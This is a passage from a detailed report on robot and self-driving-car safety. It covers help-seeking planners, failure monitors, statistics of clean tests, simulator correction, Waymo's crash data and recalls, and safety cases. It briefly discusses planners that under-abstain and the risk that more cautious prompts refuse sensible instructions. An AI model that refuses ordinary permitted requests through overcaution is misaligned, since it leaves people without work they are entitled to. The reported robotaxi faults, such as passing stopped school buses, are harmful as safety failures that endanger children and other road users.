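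A robot with a worse language model asks for help more often but doesn't fail more often. In kitchen tasks, the planner chose correctly about 87% of the time with both Google's PaLM 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, but it asked for help in 67% of cases with PaLM 2 and 86% with GPT-3.5. The guarantee covers only the choice of action, and a robot can choose the right bowl and still drop it. The kitchen robot chose correctly in 87% of trials but completed the task in 76%. Wrong answers from people lower the completion rate further. If a robot asks for help in 67% of tasks and one answer in ten is wrong, up to another 6.7% of its tasks fail.

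*ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) applies the idea to translating written instructions into temporal logic, and *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the language model together with its sets of options. *Seeing with Partial Certainty* (2025) applies it to recognising places in buildings, where the robot was correct about 12% of the time without help and always correct when it asked every time. Calibration let the designer choose a balance between these extremes. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) cautions that exchangeability is less plausible when a robot makes a sequence of decisions, and recommends calibrating decisions separately when their failures have different consequences.

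### What an answer is worth

KnowNo's designer chooses a success rate, and the robot asks as many questions as that takes, whether a question costs a second or an hour. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, start from the costs instead. Their robot has just failed at a task and can either act on its own diagnosis or ask a person what went wrong. The right repair costs 1 unit, a wrong repair adds 10, and a question costs 3. The person names the true cause 80% of the time, gives a useless answer 15% of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. If the robot's diagnosis is right with probability p, the expected costs are

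acting: p + 11(1 − p) = 11 − 10p

asking: 3 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.15(11 − 10p) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5p.

Acting and asking are equally good when the robot is right 58.8% of the time (p = 5/8.5). Below that, it should ask. If the penalty for asking is 1 unit, the break-even point rises to 82%. If the penalty is 10 units, the robot should never ask.

In practice, p is hard to know. Pathak and Krishna tested six open vision-language models of modest size on simulated failures with known causes. When the models worked from camera images, none did better than always naming the most common cause of a dropped object. Their stated confidence was also uninformative. One model reported 50 for every dropped object, and another always reported 100, even when it answered that nobody could determine the cause. None of the six sensibly adjusted how often it asked for help when the penalty for asking changed, and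 some asked every time regardless of the penalty. Designers should therefore measure p on test cases and implement the decision to ask in ordinary code.

Asking a simulated person one question raised the accuracy of four models from 40% or less to between 70% and 81%, close to the person's own 80% reliability. But the person named causes in the same words as the robot's list of options. When the replies described the cause as a bystander might ("it kept sliding right out of the fingers"), accuracy fell from 79% to 54% for one model and from 77% to 48% for another.

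A robot may also be able to get the information it needs more easily from its own sensors than from a person. A small classifier that used the gripper's force readings was right 99% of the time about why an object had slipped, while the best image classifier was right 55% of the time. Four of the six models did better than always assuming the most common cause once they received the force readings as ten lines of text.

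A robot should sometimes ask or refuse before it tries anything. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) found that about 32% of 500 questions people wrote for a household robot were too ambiguous to answer. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested planners on 6,069 instructions that called for abstention. The best planner declined 39% of them, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, the model that reads gauges, declined 16.5%. Changing the prompt raised that to 93.6% with little effort, but a designer would also need to know how many sensible instructions the more cautious version refuses.

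### Alarms for large learned policies

Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model, a single large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. These models don't produce a list of options for KnowNo to prune. They also fail often on tasks outside their training, where they typically succeed 30% to 60% of the time.

*SAFE* (2025) detects such failures from values inside the network. When a policy is failing, these values tend to fall in the same region whatever the task, so a small second network can convert them into a failure score in under a millisecond. On simulated tasks it had not seen, a failed run got a higher score than a successful one about 78% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The alarm threshold comes from conformal prediction on successful runs, which guarantees that at most a chosen share of successful runs will set off the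 alarm. It doesn't limit the share of failures the alarm misses, which is what the designer most needs to know.

Other detectors differ in the data they need and the detail they give. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) needs no recordings of failures because it looks for internal values unlike those in training and for successive plans that conflict where they overlap. *FailureSpot* (2026) scores individual moments to locate when a failure began. Identifying the type of failure is harder. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), one version of a detector identified the right type on real robots 57% of the time in familiar conditions and 16% in unfamiliar ones, compared with 20% for guessing. When a detector can't reliably identify the type of failure, a person has to find the cause.

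Unfamiliar conditions also make the alarm less reliable. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) added cluttered scenes and reworded instructions to SAFE's training and calibration data. On a real robot arm, this raised the F1 score, a combined measure of missed failures and false alarms, from 0.41 to 0.54 for one policy and from 0.75 to 0.81 for another. An alarm that went off on every run would have scored 0.73 and 0.77, better than the improved detector on the first policy. The detector's scores are averages over nine threshold settings, so a well-chosen setting may do better, but choosing one requires judging how harmful each kind of error is, which F1 does not account for.

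### When stopping is dangerous

Most robots have a red emergency button. On an arm bolted to the floor, the button stops the arm by cutting its power. Cutting the power to a humanoid would make it collapse, possibly onto somebody, so its emergency stop has to move it into a steady standing posture. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits* explains that this movement can also be dangerous, for instance if people are standing close by or the floor is slippery.

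In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict from the robot's current state whether a stop would succeed. They recorded a Unitree G1 humanoid carrying objects from a conveyor, replayed moments from the recordings in a simulator and triggered the stop at each one. They counted a moment as unsafe if the stop ended in a fall or collision. The risk was highest while the robot picked up or put down an object. An operator who gets an alarm at such a moment can move the robot somewhere safer before anybody needs to stop it.

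The team measured the monitor's accuracy in simulation at six alarm thresholds. The last three columns below assume that 10 moments in every 1,000 are unsafe.

| Alarm threshold | Unsafe moments caught | False alarms | Unsafe moments missed | Extra false alarms per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.57 | 81.5% | 11 | 1.8 | – |
| 0.55 | 89.1% | 31 | 1.1 | 27 |
| 0.53 | 94.1% | 64 | 0.6 | 65 |
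| 0.51 | 96.5% | 116 | 0.35 | 216 |
| 0.49 | 98.4% | 212 | 0.16 | 488 |
| 0.47 | 99.4% | 376 | 0.06 | 1,740 |

Suppose a false alarm costs €2 of an operator's time, a fall costs €20,000, and one missed moment in 20 coincides with an emergency stop. Each miss then costs €1,000 on average, as much as 500 false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 0.49 is just worthwhile, because each extra catch takes 488 false alarms, but lowering it to 0.47 is not. If a fall costs only €2,000, a miss costs as much as 50 false alarms and the best setting is 0.55. (In the paper's formula, unlike its results, a higher threshold means more alarms, so engineers should check which version their code uses.)

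The best threshold also depends on what the robot is doing. If 100 moments in 1,000 are unsafe instead of 10, the last step in the table adds only 158 false alarms per catch, and 0.47 becomes the best setting at the higher price. A designer could therefore use a lower threshold while the robot handles objects than while it walks. The harm from a false alarm also varies with the situation. *Risk Structures* (Gleirscher, 2019) gives the example of an airbag that inflates for no reason, which may distract a human driver but poses no such risk in a car that drives itself.

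Sun and colleagues argue that a monitor that catches over 99% of unsafe states meets the reliability requirement of SIL 2, a grade in industrial safety standards. Their monitor reached that figure in simulation, at a setting where it also raised an alarm in 38% of safe moments. In a test on five runs of the real robot, it caught 94.1% of unsafe states and raised an alarm in 30% of safe moments. It could perform worse on a different floor. When the team increased the friction in simulation, the share of unsafe states it caught fell from 89% to 75%, because the feet gripped harder and the robot tipped over them.

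### Slow, busy and unwilling people

The analysis so far assumes that a person responds promptly to every alarm. If the monitor catches a share k of failures and the person responds in time to a share r of its alarms, together they prevent only a share kr of failures. With k at 98.4% and r at 95%, that is 93.5%, so about one failure in 15 still gets through. On the bracket line, where a stoppage cost €1,000, the robot could break even only if no more than one failure in 450 got through.

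The two shares are also connected, since people who get too many false alarms start ignoring them. Moving the humanoid's threshold from 0.51 to 0.49 raises k from 96.5% to 98.4% but nearly doubles the number of alarms. If this lowers r from 95% to 93%, the operator does almost twice the work while the share of failures prevented stays at about 91.6%.

A robot can instead learn which alerts are worth raising. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained a policy to ask for help when the robot is unlikely to make progress alone and a person is likely to improve matters. Twenty people, mostly novices, each spent three ten-minute sessions supervising a four-legged Spot robot as it explored an outdoor site, while also checking pictures of objects it had detected. One session had no alerts. In another, fixed rules triggered an alert when, for example,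 the robot had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds.

| | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

Multiplying the averages gives about eight useful alerts and nine useless ones per session under the fixed rules, compared with about seven and four under the learned policy, so the policy removed mostly useless alerts. This didn't make participants trust the robot more. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the fixed rules were easier to understand because visible signs, such as the robot standing still, triggered the alerts.

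After an alert from the learned part, the robot took an average of 11 seconds to start moving again, including the time the person took to respond. At 2 metres per second, a robot that kept driving would cover 22 metres in that time. A person can therefore help a robot that can wait safely, but the backup controller has to prevent collisions.

A person who responds quickly to an alarm may still not understand it. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, consider what might happen in an imagined control tower where software recommends landing sequences. If controllers repeatedly get recommendations they have no time to understand, some will start to ignore them all, and others will accept them without checking. Because the second group responds quickly, a designer who measures only response times would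 mistake them for excellent supervisors.

People may also refuse to help. The robot in *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025) estimates how likely its partner is to agree. After two refusals in a row, the estimate fell to 5%. When the robot then explained that it couldn't use scissors, the person accepted its next two requests, and the estimate rose to 80%. The robot pesters people if the estimate is too high, while an estimate that is too low leads it to attempt jobs it usually fails at.

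## How much testing supports a decision to deploy

Monitors, safety margins and human helpers all reduce the chance that a robot's mistake does harm. To estimate the remaining chance, a team has to run the finished robot many times and count its failures. Even if the team sees no failures, the failure rate may be above zero, and the team can calculate how high it could be.

### The limit after a clean test

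If a robot fails with probability p on each trial, it completes n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A high p makes a clean test unlikely, so a clean test is evidence against a high p. By the usual convention, engineers reject any p that would produce a clean test less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit:

**p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).**

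When n is large this is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

Three of the seven sensor suites that Damera and colleagues simulated at Maryland needed no human intervention in three runs each. With so few runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 63%, so a robot that fails more often than it succeeds could have produced the same result. The lone depth camera needed one intervention, and by the same standard its failure rate could be from 2% to 86%. The runs can't show that the winning suite's extra $12,500 of sensors prevents any failures. With 300 runs and no interventions, the upper limit would fall to 1%.

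The robot saves 10 cents of labour per pick, so on the car line, where a dropped bracket costs €1,000, it breaks even at one failure in 10,000 picks. Showing that it fails less often than this takes 30,000 picks without a failure, or about 83 hours at ten seconds each, which is practical for a factory. Rare accidents are much harder to test for. An accident that costs €5 million must happen less than once in 50 million picks for its average cost per pick to stay below the 10 cents saved. Showing that would take 150 million picks without an accident, or about 47 years of non-stop work.

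If the robot fails once during the test, the upper limit on its failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, and the team needs about 470 trials to show a rate of at most 1%. But a team that plans 300 trials, and adds 173 more only if it sees exactly one failure, gives the robot a second chance to pass. A robot with a true failure rate of 1% would then pass 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) avoids this problem by using limits that remain valid whenever the team decides to stop, though these limits are usually somewhat higher for the same number of trials.

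All these limits assume that the trials are independent and come from the conditions the robot will meet in use, so 300 clean runs on one dry afternoon give little evidence of how the robot will perform in rain or at dusk. Repeating a simulated run with the same starting position and random numbers adds no evidence, because the run ends the same way each time.

The limits also assume that the software doesn't change. Strictly, a robot with a retrained detector has to be treated as a new robot, and its count starts again from zero. Most of the old evidence is probably still relevant after a small change, but the team can't use the formula to work out how much of it to keep.

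### Correcting a simulator with real runs

Simulated trials are easy to run, but a simulator's success rate may be wrong. A method called prediction-powered inference uses a few real trials to measure the error and subtracts it. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues apply this method to robots, under the name SureSim, in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025).

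The team first picks n real set-ups at random, builds a copy of each in the simulator, and runs the robot in both. It then runs N further set-ups in simulation only. The estimate of the real success rate is

**(average of the N simulated results) + (average of real − simulated over the n pairs).**

Suppose a robot succeeds in 41 of 50 real trials (82%) and in 46 of 50 simulated copies of those trials (92%). The simulated success rate is 10 percentage points too high. If the robot also succeeds in 90% of 2,000 further simulated trials, subtracting those 10 points gives a corrected estimate of 80%.

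The precision of this estimate depends on whether the simulator and the real robot fail in the same set-ups. The totals of 41 and 46 could come from five disagreements in the 50 pairs, or from seven or nine if the real robot succeeded in one or two set-ups that failed in simulation. The last column gives the number of real trials needed for the same precision without a simulator.

| Pairs with different results | Corrected estimate | Equivalent real trials |
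|---|---|---|
| 5 of 50 | 80% | 80 |
| 7 of 50 | 80% | 56 |
| 9 of 50 | 80% | 43 |

In the last row, the team would have done better to ignore the simulator. The reason is in the formula for the spread of the differences. If σᵣ and σₛ are the standard deviations of the real and simulated results, and ρ is the correlation between them across the pairs, then

variance of (real − simulated) = σᵣ² + σₛ² − 2ρσᵣσₛ.

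This is smaller than σᵣ², the variance of the real results alone, only if the correlation ρ is greater than σₛ/(2σᵣ). When the real and simulated results have equal variance, simulation reduces the number of real trials needed only if ρ is above 0.5.

Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a Franka Panda arm that picked up toy kitchen items and put them on a plate or in a box. They made 3D models of the items from photographs and compared results for 60 items in simulation and on the real arm, giving partial credit for a grasp. For a policy trained only to pick up a tomato, the correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.72. Adding 700 simulated objects narrowed the 90% confidence interval from a width of 0.187 to 0.16 and reduced the real testing needed by over 25%.

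Tests of a second policy, the general-purpose model π₀, show that the saving depends on which starting positions are included. With four positions, the correlation was 0.59 and SureSim saved over 20% of real testing. When the team left out the hardest position, the correlation fell to about zero and the saving disappeared. The simulation results separated the hard position from the easy ones but didn't predict which objects the robot would drop at the easy positions.

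More simulation can't fix this. The interval stopped shrinking after about 5,000 simulated trials, even when the number was raised to 50,000, because the remaining uncertainty came from the 60 real comparisons. *Beyond Binary Success*, a 2026 evaluation method that uses the same estimator, similarly allocates about nine-tenths of the permitted error to the gap between real and simulated results and only a tenth to the simulated average.

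Simulators often look better than this when developers compare several policies at once. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) describes a learned simulator that generates video of the results of a robot's actions, with GPT-5 judging whether the robot succeeds. Across six policies with 90 sessions each, the simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.983. That is very useful for choosing the best policy, but it is a correlation between six averages, and a simulator can get every average right while being wrong about which sessions fail. SureSim's savings depend on how well simulated and real results correlate across individual trials.

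Even a simulator that has matched the robot in every trial helps little with rare failures. Suppose the two agree in all 60 paired trials. By the formula for clean tests, they could still disagree up to 4.9% of the time. The robot could fail in exactly the cases that the simulator gets wrong, so a million simulated runs without a failure would show only that the real failure rate is below about 5%.

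Rejecting a robot that is much worse than a person takes far less testing than judging one that is about as good as a person. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. The system had 6 of the 14 driving competencies they looked for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. Deciding not to deploy it doesn't require millions of miles of testing.

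### How many miles prove that a car is safe?

Cars are the robots with the largest public record, and people already drive them well enough that deaths are rare per mile. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the US research organisation RAND, asked how far driverless cars would have to go to prove themselves. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Treating each mile as a trial, the clean-test formula gives

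n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover roughly 275 million miles. If a single death occurred, the test would have to run longer. Even with no deaths, it would show only that the cars are no worse than human drivers.

Measuring the death rate to within 20% takes far more driving. The uncertainty in a count of x deaths is about 1.96√x, so the relative error is 1.96/√x. Reducing that to 0.2 requires 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't prove safety by test-driving alone before they put cars on sale.

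"Driving to Safety" was right that a fleet of 100 cars would take too long to drive 275 million miles. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, now has thousands of cars, which drive over 4 million miles a week by Waymo's figures. At that rate, they would cover 275 million miles in about 16 months. But they drive those miles on public streets with paying passengers, so the proof of safety is available only after deployment.

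### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo publishes its crashes alongside an estimate of the number of crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes. The intervals are calculated from those counts with the Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare independent events, taking the human estimate as exact.

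| Crash outcome | Waymo | Human drivers (estimate) | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

Luck can't explain differences this large, but an unfair comparison could, so the estimate of the human crash rate matters more than the confidence intervals. Waymo's researchers base that estimate on police-reported crashes and total mileage for passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the districts where the robotaxis drive most. They also raise the human injury figure because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that increase, the reduction in injury crashes would still be 74%, instead of 82%.

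The measured safety benefit also depends on which human drivers are used for comparison. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for all human-driven cars and 90% lower than for recent models with modern driver assistance. Neither comparison isolates sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

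The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body independent of Waymo, also compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. Its researchers read the crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. With 64 crashes, the 95% interval for this reduction is roughly 59% to 75%. The crash rate was 76% lower than for human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The injury crash rate was 81% lower overall, close to Waymo's own figure.

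Waymo's cars avoid some kinds of crash much better than others. They had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. An earlier peer-reviewed analysis, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), found a 96% reduction for this type over 56.7 million miles, with an interval of 87% to 99%. Waymo's cars had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, only 48% fewer than the 169 that human drivers would have had, and these now make up almost half of Waymo's total.

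In most rear-end crashes involving a robotaxi, another vehicle hits the robotaxi from behind. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared federal reports on all driverless fleets with a national sample of human crashes. In the more serious rear-end crashes, other vehicles struck driverless cars about eight times as often as driverless cars struck them, whereas human drivers strike and are struck equally often. Sudden braking by driverless cars could cause part of this difference. Jang found no sign of that in how the cars were moving at impact, but the test is indirect.

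Jang found that nobody was aboard the driverless car in 52% of driverless crashes. Among the more serious crashes, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. Counting only occupied driverless cars raises the 28% to 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. An empty car does spare a driver from injury, but that benefit is separate from better driving and disappears when a passenger gets in. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag crashes fell just as much as injury crashes. This is good evidence for the overall result, but it doesn't show how much of the injury reduction would remain if the cars always carried passengers.

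The record also covers only Waymo, which publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. Its competitors don't, so IIHS couldn't calculate their crash rates. A company with a bad record has little reason to volunteer the figures, so Waymo's results don't show how safe driverless cars are in general.

The results also do not automatically carry over to new places. Waymo's injury crash rate varies fairly little between its cities, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles, mostly because of differences between the human drivers. In a city with quieter roads, the same robotaxi might offer a smaller advantage. The data also include almost no driving in snow, and the comparisons exclude freeways.

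### Failures that didn't show in the crash rates

While these figures were improving, Waymo recalled its software several times. In a software recall, the company changes the program, and the cars usually stay in service. The Miami Herald reports a 2025 recall of more than 1,200 vehicles after minor crashes with obstacles in the road. The later recalls mostly concern dangerous behaviour that seldom led to a crash, so it would barely affect a comparison of crash rates.

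School buses are the clearest example. American drivers must stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), published by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for a bus and then drove on before the lights went off. Austin's school district counted 19 illegal passes. In a letter quoted by Michigan Public (2025), the district wrote that one car passed "while the student was still in the road."

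Waymo changed the software on 17 November 2025 and said it believed the cars now handled school buses better than people do. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the district recorded five more incidents that month after Waymo said it had made the changes. In December the company formally recalled 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. The National Transportation Safety Board says it is examining further incidents with Austin school buses on 12 and 14 January.

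A company can conclude too soon that it has fixed such a fault. Under the clean-test formula, Waymo would need about 3,000 correct stops in a row with the new software to show that its cars illegally pass fewer than one stopped school bus in 1,000. Millions of ordinary miles provide almost no evidence about that rate, because most of them don't include a stopped school bus.

Closed freeway lanes caused similar trouble. In June 2026 Waymo recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis after some drove into freeway construction zones in San Francisco and Phoenix, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). In November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the department acted because three cars had entered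 closed construction zones near Burlingame and another had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic. The department called the robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety." Waymo said it knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem.

Days later the company issued two more recalls, one over how its cars handled closed freeway lanes and one over cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed them by hand. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that these covered all 4,488 vehicles in the fleet. The recalls are consistent with the 82% reduction in injury crashes, since that figure covers only surface streets, but they show that the company's good record on one kind of road did not guarantee good behaviour on another.

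Flooding led to another recall, of 3,791 vehicles, in May 2026. Waymo had no finished software fix, so it used weather restrictions and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads likely to flood (NHTSA, 2026). Such restrictions reduce the benefit of autonomy on rainy days, but they take effect at once and don't depend on a new perception system working correctly. Reuters (2026) also reports a federal investigation into a robotaxi that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January.

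### How many lives would waiting cost?

A later RAND report, *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), compares two imagined futures, one in which driverless cars are allowed when they are slightly safer than human drivers and one in which they are allowed only when they are nearly perfect.

| | Early deployment | Late deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
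| Safety at that point, compared with people | 10% better | about 90% better |
| Time to reach 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Safety after 2040 | about 90% better | about 90% better |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The early cars improve quickly and are about 90% safer than people by 2035. The late cars therefore have no safety advantage when they arrive, 20 years after the early ones. The early cars are also safer than people from the first day, so replacing human driving with them saves lives from the start. Under these assumptions, early deployment was almost certain to save more lives. RAND tried 500 combinations of assumptions, and early deployment saved more lives in the long term in all of them, but every combination started with cars that were at least slightly safer than people.

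Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, write that their model only works out the consequences of the user's own guesses and doesn't predict how fast automated vehicles will spread or improve. RAND also discloses that Kalra's spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, a company developing driverless vehicles, and states that this did not influence the work.

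The weak point of the early policy is that a regulator would have no way of knowing when a car had become 10% safer than human drivers. By the method in Kalra's 2016 report, it would take about 22 billion miles to show that a fleet causes 10% fewer deaths, which is over a century of driving at Waymo's current pace. If the car were instead 10% more dangerous than human drivers, early deployment would cause extra deaths until the software improved or somebody noticed the problem.

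A big advantage is much easier to detect than a small one. Waymo has driven only about one-eightieth of 22 billion miles, but it has had 3 serious crashes where 58 were expected, which leaves no reasonable doubt that its crash rate is lower than expected. Unlike in the debate RAND imagined, supporters of Waymo's robotaxis in 2026 can point to measured reductions in injuries and don't have to assume that the cars will improve.

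### Who bears the risk of early deployment?

On Waymo's figures, delay has a high price. Waymo estimates that its cars prevent one serious-injury crash every eight days, so taking them off the road for a year would allow about 45 such crashes. This assumes that people would drive the same distance instead. Robotaxis also cover empty miles between passengers, but it would take more than five robotaxi miles for every human mile replaced before injury crashes rose. (Trips that replace walking or a train ride are a different matter, since they add crashes from the first mile.)

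Opponents object that some of the people at risk, such as a child getting off a school bus, didn't agree to take part the way a robotaxi passenger does. The usual reply is that pedestrians never agreed to share the road with drunk or distracted drivers either, and Waymo's cars had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians where human drivers would have had 93. This reply is convincing for pedestrians as a group but weaker for smaller groups whose risk may have gone up. The published figures don't include a separate rate for children at bus stops, so a large fall in the total could hide an increase for them.

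The other objection is that some kinds of accident may not have happened yet. If Waymo's cars have never had a particular kind of accident in 271.3 million miles, the true rate of that accident could still be 3/271.3 million, or about 1.1 per 100 million miles. That is as high as the death rate for American drivers in the RAND report. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths, and its "serious injury or death" category doesn't list deaths separately.

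At the present scale, though, an accident of that kind would happen at most about twice a year. If each one killed one person, the deaths would have to be weighed against about 45 serious-injury crashes avoided, some of which would also have been fatal. The risk of this unseen accident would justify reversing the decision only if a death counts for more than 20 times as much as an average serious crash.

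This calculation fails when a single cause affects many cars, because the miles are then no longer independent. Human drivers make their mistakes separately, but every Waymo car runs much the same software. IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* reports that robotaxis stopped in traffic and caused gridlock during the widespread power cuts in San Francisco in December 2025. The 271.3 million miles include very few city-wide blackouts and perhaps no major earthquake, so the relevant n for such events is close to zero, however far the fleet has driven.

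Kalra also told RAND's writers that public anger over one crash, even by a fairly safe car, could stop the whole industry and lead to the most deaths in the long run. She therefore thinks the right time to deploy is between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". This political risk is a reason for caution even for someone who cares only about the total number of lives saved.

The evidence is strong enough to justify keeping Waymo's cars on the surface streets where they already drive. It doesn't yet justify driving on freeways, and it can't show how the cars would behave in snow or an earthquake. Regulators can decide each case separately, as California did when it barred the robotaxis only from freeways.

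A company can limit its exposure to shared faults in a similar way, by releasing new software to a few cars first. Suppose an update contains a fault that causes one injury crash every 100,000 miles. If the whole fleet gets it at once and drives 4 million miles a week, there will be about 40 such crashes in the first week. If only 1% of the cars get it, there will be about one every two and a half weeks. The company will take longer to notice the fault, but if it then needs a week to find and remove it, probably nobody will be injured during that week.

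## What safety assurance has settled and what it has not

Before a warehouse owner switches on a robot, somebody has to explain why its tests, margins, filters and monitors are enough to keep the danger to people in that building acceptably low. Safety engineers call this explanation a safety case. They largely agree on how to build one, but not on how much danger may remain or whether the robot's usefulness should count in the decision.

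### A safety case for a warehouse robot

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) uses the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment".

Suppose a company wants 20 robots to carry boxes through the aisles of one warehouse. A learned detector slows each robot when it sees a person. A separate laser scanner, with no learned parts, stops the robot if anything comes too close. The robots pass people 300,000 times a year, and the company will accept at most one injury in ten years, or one in 3 million encounters. (All the figures are invented.)

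To show by testing alone that injuries happen at most once in 3 million encounters, the company would need about 9 million encounters without an injury, or 30 years of work. A safety case can show this faster by arguing that an injury happens only if the detector and the scanner both fail. If the detector fails at most once in 1,000 encounters, the scanner fails at most once in 3,000, and the failures are independent, both fail together at most once in 3 million. By the clean-test formula, showing the two separate failure rates takes about 12,000 trials in total.

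| Claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The detector misses at most 1 person in 1,000 | 3,000 staged encounters without a miss | Everyone in the trials was standing |
| The scanner fails to stop the robot at most once in 3,000 times | 9,000 trials without a failure | The floor was dry |
| The two do not fail together | A search for shared causes | The search may have missed one |
| The robots stay in the aisles | Tests at the edge of the map | Somebody may move the shelves |

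The third row allows the company to run 12,000 trials instead of 9 million, so it deserves the most suspicion. It could fail when a worker is on a stepladder, because few training pictures show people on ladders and a scanner beam 20 centimetres above the floor can pass between a ladder's legs. If one encounter in 10,000 involves a stepladder and both parts fail in every such encounter, the robots will hit 30 people a year. The company could add a higher scanner or ban ladders from the aisles, but someone would first have to recognise that ladders are a hazard.

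Engineers call such a doubt a defeater. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) collects examples from published cases so that teams can search for defeaters systematically, partly to counter confirmation bias. A tool such as VERITAS can supply proofs and test results for the middle column of the table, but people still have to find the defeaters.

### AMLAS, a method for the learned part

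Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) to help engineers build the safety argument for a learned part such as the detector. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages and illustrates them with a network that recognises road signs.

1. Scope: work out which accidents the network could contribute to. A car that misses a stop sign may enter a junction at speed.
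2. Requirements: turn those accidents into limits on the network's errors, such as the share of stop signs it may miss.
3. Data: collect pictures that cover the conditions of use, with separate sets for training, internal tests and verification.
4. Training: train several networks and choose one that meets the limits.
5. Verification: test it on difficult pictures that played no part in development.
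6. Deployment: install it on the real hardware, test it again, and monitor whether the assumptions still hold.

Each stage comes with a template argument that developers complete with their own evidence. The method also includes a small trade-off between missed signs and false ones. If several networks meet the limits, developers can choose from the Pareto front of these two errors, and they must record their reasons.

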